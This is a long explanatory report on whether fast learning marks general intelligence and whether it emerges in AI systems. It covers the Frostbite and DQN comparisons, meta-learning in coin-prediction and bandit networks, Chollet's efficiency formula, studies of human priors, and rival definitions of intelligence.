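# Fast learning as a mark of general intelligence, and whether it emerges in AI systems without being designed in

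## What fast learning means, and what it would be for it to emerge

In AI research, fast learning means getting good at an unfamiliar task after little experience of it. Some researchers, most famously François Chollet, define general intelligence as this ability rather than as the range of things a system can already do. A separate, practical question is whether engineers have to build the ability into an AI system or whether it appears by itself when a large enough system trains on varied enough material. Answers differ partly because people mean different things by "fast" and "emerge".

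In Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983, the player hops across drifting ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out, and a floe adds a piece only while it is white. Someone new to the game can grasp the basics in a few minutes. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), a 2015 program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score, trained on 200 million frames of Frostbite, or about 924 hours of play. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake and colleagues (2016) compare the DQN with the professional player used as its benchmark, who had practised for about two hours. The DQN had nearly 500 times as much experience but reached less than a tenth of the professional's score. Two of the researchers then tried the game. After watching an expert on YouTube for two minutes and practising for at most 20, both scored about as well as the professional or better.

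A test with two players who know what result they hope for is weak evidence, and the DQN is far behind current systems. Improved versions had already reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score when the paper came out, though one of them was still at about 46% after 231 hours. Even allowing for both objections, there was a gap in learning speed between people and the programs of that time.

A reviewer of the paper made the better point that a person and a DQN are not solving the same task, because the person has spent years dealing with objects, goals and other games, while the DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this restated their own argument. Learning quickly depends on priors, the knowledge and built-in assumptions that a learner brings to a new task, so what needs explaining is where the priors come from and how a learner uses them within minutes. *Human-Level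 Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis and colleagues, 2021), which compared later relatives of the DQN with people on simple games, adds that nobody had designed those programs to learn as quickly as possible. Their slowness is therefore weak evidence about what happens when somebody does, or when training happens to favor fast learning.

### How a network with fixed weights can learn

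A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts through many small corrections and that usually stay fixed once the network is in use. Its activations are the temporary values it computes as it runs. The DQN stored everything it learned about Frostbite in its weights.

So it is natural to suppose that a network stops learning when its weights stop changing. A coin is enough to show otherwise, and Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, work the case through. A network has to predict the tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. The tosses come in episodes, an episode being one bounded stretch of activity within which a system can gather new information and use it. Here that is ten tosses of one coin. At each step the network receives the last toss together with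 its own memory, a set of activations carried over from the step before, and it puts out a prediction and an updated memory:

(prediction, new memory) = f(last toss, old memory)

The weights fix f once and for all. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the best possible prediction after h heads in n tosses is

P(heads) = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

That gives 1/2 before the first toss, 2/3 after one head, 4/5 after three heads in a row, and 4/6 if the fourth toss is tails. The formula stays the same throughout, and so do the weights of a network that computes it. The predictions still get better because they depend on the counts of heads and tails so far, which the network keeps in its memory.

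Ortega and colleagues did not write that formula into their network. They trained a network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 episodes, each with a new coin. After every hundred episodes, they adjusted the weights to lower a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network had assigned to the side that came up. A fixed guess does badly because the coin changes each time and nothing in the input identifies it, so only the tosses so far are useful. When the researchers mapped the trained network's memory states, they found a lattice strikingly similar to the one that ideal counting produces, in which heads-then-tails leads to the same state as tails-then-heads.

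The slow training that sets the weights is the outer loop, and the quick adaptation that the trained network then carries out is the inner loop. Meta-learning is training over many related tasks so that the system can learn a further one quickly. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the inner loop can have very different properties from the outer loop that shaped it, and can go on learning with the weights frozen. In the coin network, the inner loop in effect counts, while the outer loop makes tiny corrections to the weights.

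How quickly the inner loop can learn depends on the tasks in the outer loop. If the training had used only two-headed and two-tailed coins, the ideal prediction would become certain after a single toss, and the network would be useless with an ordinary coin. The reviewer's point about Frostbite applies here too, since the coin network also has priors, which it acquired in training.

For a language model, the episode is a conversation or a single prompt. In-context learning is improvement at a task from examples or feedback in that input, with the weights unchanged.

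The use of "inner loop" and "outer loop" varies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reserves "inner loop" for updating a model's parameters on the examples of one task, and "outer loop" for tuning settings such as the learning rate across tasks. What a network learns in an inner loop also need not be stored in its activations. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) distinguishes networks that store what they learn during an episode in their activity from networks that store it in their connections, which change during the episode.

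### Three things that go by the name

The coin network adapts to a new coin within ten tosses, but it needed a million tosses of training to be able to do this. Its memory resets when the episode ends, so it retains nothing about the coin. Whether it is a fast learner depends on which of these facts one considers.

Within-episode adaptation is improvement during an episode that results from what happened in it. This is the plain meaning of "fast learning", and the one this report uses unless it says otherwise. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A system can adapt very well within an episode even if its training was very sample-inefficient. Continual learning is a demanding form of retention, in which a system gains skills and knowledge over a long period of use without losing earlier ones.

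Writers easily switch between these meanings. Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, discuss the concern that deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial and reward) is too sample inefficient to be a plausible model of human learning, and they treat "too sample inefficient" as meaning "too slow". *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) is more careful, and describes a single system that learns sample-efficiently in its activations and sample-inefficiently in its weights. For Ortega and colleagues, meta-learning lets a system learn a new task with few resources, but the training beforehand requires a great many.

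Experience is just as hard to count for people. The professional's learning time on Frostbite could be counted as two hours, or as two hours plus a few decades of earlier experience. The biological reading of the two loops in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* adds still more, since evolution is the outer loop and a lifetime's learning the inner one. No starting point is neutral, so any figure for learning speed has to come with a statement of what experience it leaves out. Wall-clock time can be set aside. Lake and colleagues note that the time a network spends computing is a different quantity from the game time it has experienced, and can be longer.

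Retention is easy to overlook because many tests stop when the episode does. A person who learned Frostbite on Monday will still have some of that skill on Tuesday. The DQN also kept its skill, in its weights, but its developers trained a new network for each game, so practice at one game did not help with the next. Ortega and colleagues doubt that perfect retention is the right goal, since a finite model cannot hold an unlimited set of skills. They suggest measuring how fast a learner recovers an old skill, which would make retention a form of fast learning.

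### Four routes, and the one that counts as emergence

Suppose a programmer builds a coin predictor by setting up two counters and typing in the formula. She has written the learning rule by hand, so the program's ability to learn is designed in. The same is true of EMPA, a far more ambitious game-playing system built by Tsividis and colleagues, who gave it human-like capacities for modelling a game, exploring it and planning.

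Ortega and colleagues wrote no rule for their coin network, but they chose training that would reward adaptation, giving the network a memory and a new coin with a hidden bias in every episode. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) made the same kind of choice for tasks with rewards. Each episode brings a new task from a family of related ones, the network's input includes its last action and the reward that followed, and training adjusts the weights to raise the total reward.

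Now suppose a network trains to predict the next item in an enormous mixed record that happens to include runs of tosses from various coins. Estimating each coin's bias from the run so far lowers the penalty, so the network may learn to do it, even though nobody designed the training with coins in mind. Ortega and colleagues argue that something like this can occur even when all the data come from a single source. A learner with a finite memory, reading an endless stream, must return to some memory state again and again. If we cut the stream at each return, every piece looks like a new episode that starts from the same memory state but with the source in a different condition. A learner that trains on a long enough window of the stream therefore gets many small tasks that nobody arranged. Ortega and colleagues call this spontaneous meta-learning, and warn that it is hard to control what such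 a system will learn to learn. For language, Hahn (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, tries to work out the conditions under which plain next-word prediction has this effect.

The remaining route adds machinery around a finished model. For example, a program can tally the tosses and write the tally into every new input to a predictor that doesn't use history. Such software is called a harness. It controls what input the model gets, what it may do and what information it keeps between steps, but usually leaves the model's weights unchanged. Test-time training does update the weights, using the examples of the task the model faces in a test, but it also belongs here because engineers add the updating procedure after the main training is over.

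All of these coin predictors could behave identically. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, prove a related equivalence for a narrow class of models. With squared error, a linear final layer and fixed features, adjusting parameters explicitly and adapting implicitly both amount to kernel ridge regression, a standard method that predicts from the similarity between a new case and past ones. A test score alone therefore cannot show whether an ability emerged, and one also has to know how the system came about.

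Whether fast learning emerged also depends on what "emerged" means. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, use "emergence" for behaviour that training induces implicitly and nobody constructs explicitly. The counting in the coin network is emergent by that standard, since no one wrote it. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) likewise describes a learning strategy as emerging in networks like those Wang and colleagues trained. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found other writers using the word for sudden jumps in test scores as models grow, or for any ability that was not explicitly trained. They themselves want evidence of a new and simpler level of description inside the system, much as fluid dynamics replaces the positions of single molecules with bulk quantities such as pressure. They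 do not think a sudden jump is necessary.

Their discussion also contrasts designed products with the piezoelectricity of quartz, its capacity to produce a voltage under pressure. Engineers rarely call a designed product emergent, because it does what its design aimed at, whereas piezoelectricity was never a target of design, learning or selection. Applied to fast learning, this contrast gives a strict sense of the word in which an ability is emergent if nobody chose any part of the system or its training in order to produce it. The coin network, the hand-written rule and the harness are not emergent in this sense, and only the case in which adaptation happens to help can be.

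The penalty rewards adaptation in that case too, and the arithmetic of training is the same whatever the engineers intended. Strict emergence therefore depends partly on people's intentions, so an ability can be emergent in one model and partly designed into the next. This happens when engineers notice that a certain kind of data produces quick adaptation and add more of it for that reason. The strict sense is still useful for prediction, because an ability that appeared without anyone seeking it may well appear again in a system whose builders are not looking for it.

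Most real cases mix the routes. In *AutoHebb* (2026), a hand-written Hebbian rule, which changes connections according to the activity of the units they join, updates some of a network's weights during each episode. Those weights reset to zero before the next episode. An outer loop sets all the other weights so that the rule works well. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes another mixture, in which people choose ordinary gradient descent (correcting weights in small steps) as the inner loop, and the outer loop finds good starting weights for it. A language-model agent may owe some of its adaptation to next-word prediction, some to later training on tasks its makers picked to develop that ability, and some to its harness.

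With mixtures this common, a single yes-or-no question about emergence does not get far. Four smaller ones do better.

- What did the builders aim at? A research paper usually gives the answer. With a commercial model it may take guesswork, since the training data is often secret.
- What adapted? It may be the weights, the activations or a file of notes in the harness, and sometimes several of these at once.
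- How fast? Tosses, moves, examples and hours of play are different units, and a figure in any of them means little without the priors that the learner started from.
- What lasted? A model with fixed weights and an empty memory begins every episode where it began the last one. The same model in a harness that saves its notes may not.

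## Chollet's definition: intelligence as the efficiency of learning

Chollet's case for learning speed rests on the fact that a computer can play chess well without the full range of human reasoning. In the 1970s many people thought the game required that full range. The AI pioneer Allen Newell listed planning, perception, memory and several kinds of learning among the abilities it involves, and people do use these when they play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible moves, using chess knowledge that its programmers had written in. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that the project taught researchers very little about human thought and produced a program that was useless outside similar board games.

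### How to buy skill

Chollet argues that skill at chess is evidence of general ability in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using abilities that would also help with many other things, whereas developers can give a machine the skill by other means.

Developers can give a system skill at a task by writing in the knowledge themselves. An engineer can work out the answer to an IQ-test puzzle and type it up as a program, which will solve the puzzle even though the engineer did the thinking. Developers can also supply large amounts of data. For example, a table could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handle a new situation by copying the move from the most similar entry. Chollet says that with enough entries, such a table could handle any game in which developers can generate unlimited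 play. It would still be useless for anything unlike its entries. His real example was OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet thought that the deep networks of 2019 were much like the table, though he allowed that later methods might generalize more strongly. His definition doesn't depend on whether he was right about this, because it requires only the observation that a skill looks the same however the developers produced it. A measure of intelligence therefore has to include what it took to produce the skill.

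*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* had made a related argument three years earlier. In its Frostbite comparison, an improved version of the DQN scored less than 3.5% of the professional's score after two hours of play, the same amount of practice the professional had, while random play scores about 1.5%. This result suits Chollet's purpose better than the 500-fold gap in total experience.

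Lake and colleagues also considered what a learner can do with what it has learned. The standard collection of handwritten digits contains 6,000 training images of each digit, and networks trained on it came very close to human accuracy. A person can recognize a new character after seeing it once, and can then draw new examples of it, divide it into strokes or invent another character in the same style. Similarly, someone who has learned Frostbite can try for the lowest possible score, or try to beat a friend by just a little. The DQN would have needed retraining for each new goal. In Chollet's terms, each of these goals is a further task, and a good learner can master many of them with little extra experience.

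### The formula

Chollet separates a learning system from the "skill programs" it produces, each of which handles one task. A procedure that trains networks to play games is a system in this sense, and the finished network for one game is a skill program. Skill belongs to the program and intelligence to the system. A curriculum, C, is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system learns from. For a system that has to reach a set level of skill on each task, the definition is

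I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

where the sum runs over the curricula that bring the system to the required level.

- θ is the required level of skill, and ω is the value that the person doing the measuring puts on reaching it.
- p(C) is the probability of a curriculum. Curricula that end in failure add nothing, so a system that succeeds only half the time gets about half the credit.
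- GD is generalization difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond what the training situations called for.
- P stands for priors, the part of the solution that the system contained at the start.
- E is experience, the relevant new information that the system received along the way.

GD, P and E all rest on algorithmic complexity. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s, and H(s | r) is that length when the program can also consult r. Let Sol be the shortest program with the required skill, Train the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training, and S the system before it starts. Then

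P = [ H(Sol) − H(Sol | S) ] / H(Sol)

GD = H(Sol | Train, S) / H(Sol)

E = Σ [ H(Sol | S now) − H(Sol | S now, new data) ] / H(Sol)

For each step of training, the sum in E adds what a perfect learner in the system's current state could have learned from the new data. If the system fails to learn a point, that point counts again each time it reappears, so a slow learner's E can exceed 1. Once the system has learned the point, repeating it adds nothing to E.

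Chollet's prose describes GD as the fraction of the solution that Train explains, but his formula gives the fraction that Train leaves unexplained. He illustrates the idea with labelled points on a line. Suppose that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits both points is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

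In a made-up example, a single task has ω and θ both equal to 1 and a solution 100 bits long. Learners A and B each start with 40 of those bits, so P is 0.4 for both. The other 60 come in two lessons of 30 bits each. A absorbs each lesson completely the first time, while B absorbs 10 bits at a time and needs each lesson three times. They finish with the same program and the same skill, and we assume GD is 0.2 for both.

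A's experience is 30 + 30 = 60 bits, or E = 0.6. Each of B's two lessons counts as 30, then 20, then 10 bits, so B's experience is 120 bits, or E = 1.2.

A: 0.2 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.2

B: 0.2 / (0.4 + 1.2) = 0.125

A and B would score the same on any test of final skill. B needed three times as many lessons, but by the formula A is only 1.6 times as intelligent, because the formula counts bits of useful information and adds the same priors to both.

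Another learner, C, absorbs lessons as well as A does but already knows 70 of the 100 bits. C needs only one lesson and finishes in half the time. Yet P + E is 0.7 + 0.3, the same total as A's, so with the same GD the two get the same score. C's score would probably be lower, because a learner who knows more at the start has less left to work out. A program with the whole solution built in has a GD of zero and scores zero. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as learning speed adjusted for prior knowledge, which can rank learners quite differently from the time they take to learn.

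### How much of human speed is a head start

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured the head start directly. They built a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They redrew the game in several ways without changing its underlying structure. For each main version, they recruited 120 people who had played no other version and told them nothing about the goal.

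| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures (ice cream for spikes, fire for ladders) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders that no longer look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among identical-looking decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues masked | 20 | 40 |

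The last average probably makes the players look better than they were, because many people gave up before finishing and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others going. Dubey and colleagues then made an even harder version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. Although they had played the earlier game hundreds of times, they found this one extremely hard.

The researchers gave a learning program a smaller game because the full one was too difficult for it. The program needed about 4 million actions whether or not the pictures made sense, while people needed about 3,000 when they did and 6,500 when they didn't. Hiding the objects made no significant difference to the program either. Only drawing similar things differently slowed it down, to nearly half its speed. The researchers attributed this to the type of network, which has a prior about visual similarity built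 into it.

Familiar pictures explain a large part of human speed, but in the small game the program still needed about 600 times as many actions as people who played without them. Even that gap doesn't measure learning ability alone, because the players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people assumed that a princess was the goal, went straight to her and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

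Lake and Chollet would account for these results differently. Lake and colleagues treat early assumptions about objects, agents, number and space as ingredients of human-like learning. Chollet agrees that such assumptions help people learn well, but he wants to subtract knowledge about the world before comparing intelligence. He does not subtract knowledge about how to learn, because he considers that to be intelligence itself. He admits that the boundary between the two is fluid, and the players' most useful cue, that things that stand out are worth visiting, could be either a fact about objects or a strategy for exploring. The cue would go into P and lower a person's score if it is a fact, but it is part of what the score is meant to capture if it is a strategy.

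Work on animals raises a further difficulty, because the same animal can learn at very different speeds on different tasks. In *Learning, fast and slow*, Meister (2022) estimated how many bits animals learn per rewarded or punished experience. A mouse exploring a labyrinth learns about 10 bits of information about a route from ten rewards. The same mouse, learning to tell visual patterns apart in a box, learns a fraction of one bit from 5,000 rewards. Across his survey, animals learn standard laboratory decision tasks at least 10,000 times more slowly than natural ones. These figures are rough, but Meister points out that an error of a factor of two hardly matters when the differences are this large.

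Task complexity can't be the reason, since the slowest cases include simple choices between two options. Meister suggests that the animal finds the lesson implausible, because touching a pole with a whisker has no obvious connection to juice. He argues that if the idea is 1,000 times less plausible than a natural one, the animal should want 1,000 times stronger evidence, which could account for thousands of trials. But evidence from independent trials multiplies, so if each trial doubled the odds in favor of the strange idea, ten trials would be enough. Implausibility explains thousands of trials only if each one provides very little evidence. Meister also discusses a different explanation, in which genes or slow earlier learning have already given the brain a way of representing natural events that lets its connections link them quickly. On either account, the speed comes from preparation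 for particular kinds of task, so a measure of how fast mice learn would depend mostly on which tasks were chosen.

### Applying the formula

The formula requires a number for priors, which nobody can calculate exactly. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that H depends on the programming language used. Mathematicians usually ignore this because switching languages changes H by at most a constant, but Chollet divides one H by another. If GD is 1/100 in one language, it becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or nearly 1, in a language that adds a million bits to every program, so the same task goes from trivial to nearly as hard as possible. Fixing one language would solve that problem, but H is also uncomputable, and no computable function stays within a fixed distance of it. Gurevich concludes that the mathematics can serve as inspiration and that Chollet's approach doesn't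 really rest on it.

Chollet calls it impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully. He recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, by how much experience each needs to reach a level of skill that all of them can attain on the same tasks. His own test, ARC, consists of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The puzzles assume only basic notions of objects, agents, numbers and geometry. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it should be impossible to prepare for any of the puzzles in advance. Chollet's approach is sensible for systems that do have similar prior knowledge, but it is hard to see how a person and a language model trained on an enormous amount of text could have it.

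*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a later test made of unexplained games, simplifies further by reducing efficiency to action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to solve a game on first contact, with human players as the standard. Fewer moves mean less data and less exposure to risk, and anyone can count moves for both people and machines. But the count leaves out what the player already knew, and would rate learner C twice as good as learner A.

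### Rival definitions

Many researchers instead define intelligence by what a system can do. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's much-quoted 2007 summary defines it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) describes their formal version as total performance over many environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Definitions like these are useful for judging whether a system can do a job, since skill that comes from built-in knowledge or extensive training works just as well as skill learned efficiently. Chollet accepts this when the job is all that matters.

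Whether current AI systems count as generally intelligent can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems already have general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition considered, only the performance-based one supported the claim. Chollet's family did not, nor did the family that includes Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which is based on the full human profile of abilities and under which current systems show large gaps, especially in long-term memory. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise mainly illustrates how much the definitions differ.

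Others doubt that learning efficiency captures what people mean by intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including learning efficiency, and prefers one based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant for a comment, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Chollet's answer to this sort of complaint is that he claims only to have found a definition that points research in a useful direction, not the one true definition.

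The definition received further support in 2026, but the quality of that support is mixed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, reports that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and takes this to confirm Chollet's insight. But the figure compares scores with running costs, and Chollet treats the efficient use of computing power as separate from the efficient use of information. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites large neural networks' trouble with the puzzles. That is a poor reason to favor the definition, which would be no worse if the networks solved them all.

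A better argument for defining intelligence by learning comes from Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who reject the phrase "general intelligence" altogether. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they observe that defining intelligence by performance means testing an ever-growing list of tasks, while the speed at which a system adapts to a new task is an obvious measure of learning. They adopt that measure themselves. Testers still have to choose tasks, as Meister's mice show, but they can sample new ones without trying to cover them all.

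### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues think humans are specialists who don't notice what they are unable to do. People are good at tasks that mattered for survival and quick to learn related ones. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with ordinary computer programs, and seems good only because other people are worse. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider a brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and data, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

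If efficiency is what matters, arguing that humans could master any game given unlimited time and data does little to show that they are general, since a lookup table could do the same. The Carlsen example is equally irrelevant because it concerns how strong a player becomes. Goldfeder and colleagues' own measure would compare how much chess Carlsen and the program each needed to reach their strength.

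Chollet mostly agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues on the facts. People easily find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, and that any measure of intelligence has to specify the range of tasks it covers. For now he would use human tasks, because they are the only range that people can meaningfully assess. Goldfeder and colleagues call "general in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms. They would include any task with utility, whether or not people can do it, but they don't define "utility". Both sides want to measure learning across a range of tasks, and their dispute is over which tasks to include in the average.

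### Necessary, sufficient or only evidence

Calling fast learning the mark of general intelligence might mean that nothing can be generally intelligent without it, and Chollet's definition implies this. Under his definition, a machine built with expert skill in every existing occupation but unable to learn anything else would score close to zero, which seems strange. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) avoids this problem by treating what a system has already acquired as a separate quantity from learning efficiency, which it defines as useful structure gained per unit of energy spent. A system that has stopped learning then has zero efficiency at acquiring structure, "not zero intelligence". But the expert machine would be unable to learn any occupation invented later. The claim that fast learning is necessary is most convincing for a system that has to cope with things its makers did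 not foresee.

The claim that fast learning is sufficient for general intelligence is much weaker. A rat learns to fear a signal after a single electric shock, and the coin-predicting network adapts within ten tosses, but neither is generally intelligent. Chollet's formula handles such cases by averaging over a range of tasks, so a narrow learner can still score high if the range is narrow. Speed also means little if the learner stops improving at a low level of skill, so Chollet fixes the required level in advance. A definition that specifies a wide range of tasks and a high level of skill includes much of what supporters of breadth and performance wanted to count.

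Gurevich makes the most cautious claim, that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. That is reason enough to test for it, even without an agreed definition of intelligence. But a system that masters a new game in a few minutes may be a very good learner, or it may have trained on a thousand similar games. Slow learning is equally ambiguous, since the people who took 20 minutes over Dubey and colleagues' masked game were presumably no less intelligent than those who finished the original in two.

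## A learning procedure that appeared inside networks trained on bandit games

The coin network only had to predict, but a network playing a game also has to choose, and its choices determine what it finds out. The simplest such games are bandit tasks, in which the player repeatedly picks one of several options without knowing at the start how often each one gives a reward. The name comes from slot machines, and the options are called arms. In 2016 two groups trained networks on thousands of different bandit games, froze the weights, and found that the networks could still learn new games.

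One group was Wang and colleagues at DeepMind. The other was Duan, Schulman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley and OpenAI, who wrote *RL²* (2016). The title is short for fast reinforcement learning through slow reinforcement learning.

### The set-up and the scores

Both groups used recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step as the coin network did. The input was the last action and its reward, and the output was a probability for each action. In the first experiment by Wang and colleagues, an episode was 100 pulls on two arms, and each arm had its own chance of giving a reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network had 48 memory units and trained on 20,000 episodes, then played 300 new ones with the learning rate set to zero. Its memory was reset before each episode.

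Duan and colleagues let the network's memory persist through several runs of the same task and reset it only when the task changed. In a maze, for instance, the network could explore during the first run and go straight to the target in the second. Training raised the total reward over all the runs. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 2026, points out that the network needs no instruction to explore, because finding things out early raises the reward later.

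Bandit tasks are a good place to start because statisticians have studied them for decades and have strong hand-designed methods to compare against. Thompson sampling makes a random guess at each arm's payout, weighted by the evidence so far, and plays the arm with the best guess. UCB1 gives a bonus to arms that it has seldom tried. The Gittins index is the ideal solution for a certain kind of endless game, though in practice it has to be approximated. Duan and colleagues averaged the total reward over 1,000 games of each size:

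| Game | Random play | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network matched the best methods in the shorter games and fell behind in the longest. Its small wins mean little, since the designers of the published methods mostly had long games in mind. In the DeepMind experiment, the network did better than Thompson sampling and a version of UCB but worse than the Gittins index. That comparison somewhat overstates the network's performance, because Wang and colleagues reported the average of the best five of 100 training settings.

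### One win on arm A

The easiest game in the DeepMind paper is simple enough to follow by hand. One arm pays 90% of the time and the other 10%, and chance decides before each episode which is which. Suppose that the first pull is on arm A and wins. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is the good arm rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The expected reward of pulling A again is then

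0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

while a pull of B has an expected reward of only 0.18. If the first pull had lost, the two figures would be the other way round.

The network can learn these numbers without Bayes' rule because they appear as frequencies in the training games. In a typical 1,000 games that open with a pull of A, A is the good arm in 500, and 450 of those opening pulls win. A is the bad arm in the other 500, and 50 of those pulls win. So 500 games open with a win, and if the player pulls A again in all of them, it wins 405 + 5 = 410 times, or 82%.

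Now let s be the probability that the network stays with A after that first win. Its expected reward on the second pull is

0.82s + 0.18(1 − s) = 0.18 + 0.64s

which goes up whenever s does. Training that adjusts the weights to raise the reward will therefore push s towards 1, and by the same reasoning it will make the network switch after a loss. A network that ignored its history would have no way to gain anything, since each arm is good in half the games and any fixed mixture of the two earns 0.5 per pull.

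Over ten pulls, ignoring history earns 5 on average. Staying after every win and switching after every loss earns about 7.9. The best strategy keeps a tally. It adds one for a win on A or a loss on B, subtracts one for a loss on A or a win on B, and plays A when the tally is positive. This strategy earns about 8.4. A player who knew the good arm from the start would earn 9.

All of this depends on the network receiving its rewards as input. When Wang and colleagues removed this input, the network played at chance level even on this game. The outer loop still used the rewards to adjust the weights, but the inner loop had no rewards to learn from.

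### How much the networks learned to do

Networks trained on the 90/10 game, or on a 75/25 version, did well on a 60/40 version they had never played. The same tally gives the best play in all of these games, so a network that had learned it didn't need to learn anything new, though Wang and colleagues took the result as a sign of generalization beyond the training games. When they tested the networks on arms with unrelated payouts, training on the linked arms hurt performance. The tally counts a loss on A as evidence in favor of B, which is wrong if the arms are independent.

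In the 90/10 game, a player learns as much from the arm that looks better as from the other, so the game doesn't test whether a player will give up reward for information. Wang and colleagues built a harder game that does, with eleven arms and only five pulls. Nine arms always paid 1 and one paid 5, and the position of the 5 changed between episodes. The last arm paid 0.55 on average and never more than 1, but the exact amount revealed where the 5 was. A player who tries one arm after another to find the 5 can expect about 11 in total, while a player who pulls the informative arm first, and then the arm that pays 5, can expect about 20.6. The trained network pulled the informative arm first.

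In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and five colleagues propose that the brain does something similar. The dopamine system, they suggest, slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then does the fast learning. In one experiment, the payout odds kept swapping in some stretches of play and held steady in others. People give more weight to recent results when the odds are unstable, and the frozen network did too. About 37% of its memory units carried information about how unstable the odds were.

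The most striking experiment copies one that the psychologist Harry Harlow published in 1949. He showed each monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which always had food under it, and let it choose several times while the objects changed sides at random. He then repeated this with new pairs. The monkeys learned the first pairs slowly, but after a few hundred they needed only one trial, because they could tell from either result, right or wrong, which object had the food.

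Wang and colleagues adapted the task for the network by replacing the objects with photographs on a simulated screen. Each episode used a new pair, and the network chose a picture by turning its view to it. With its weights frozen and photographs it had never seen, the trained network guessed on the first trial and chose correctly from the second trial on. It did equally well after the researchers trained it on a version in which the unrewarded picture was new every time, so it had not simply learned to recognize a familiar pair.

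But only 28% of the 50 networks reached this level, after about 100,000 episodes on each of 32 parallel copies of the task. Much of the early training went into learning to see the pictures and keep facing the screen, which monkeys can already do. After first beating chance, the successful networks still took a median of 4,875 more episodes to reach the top score. The outer loop that produced one-trial learning in the inner loop was therefore much slower than the monkeys' own practice.

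### Was it a surprise?

In their 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues say three conditions are together sufficient for one learning algorithm to give rise to a second, more efficient one. The system must be a recurrent network whose input includes its recent actions and rewards, reinforcement learning must adjust its weights, and the network must face a series of related tasks.

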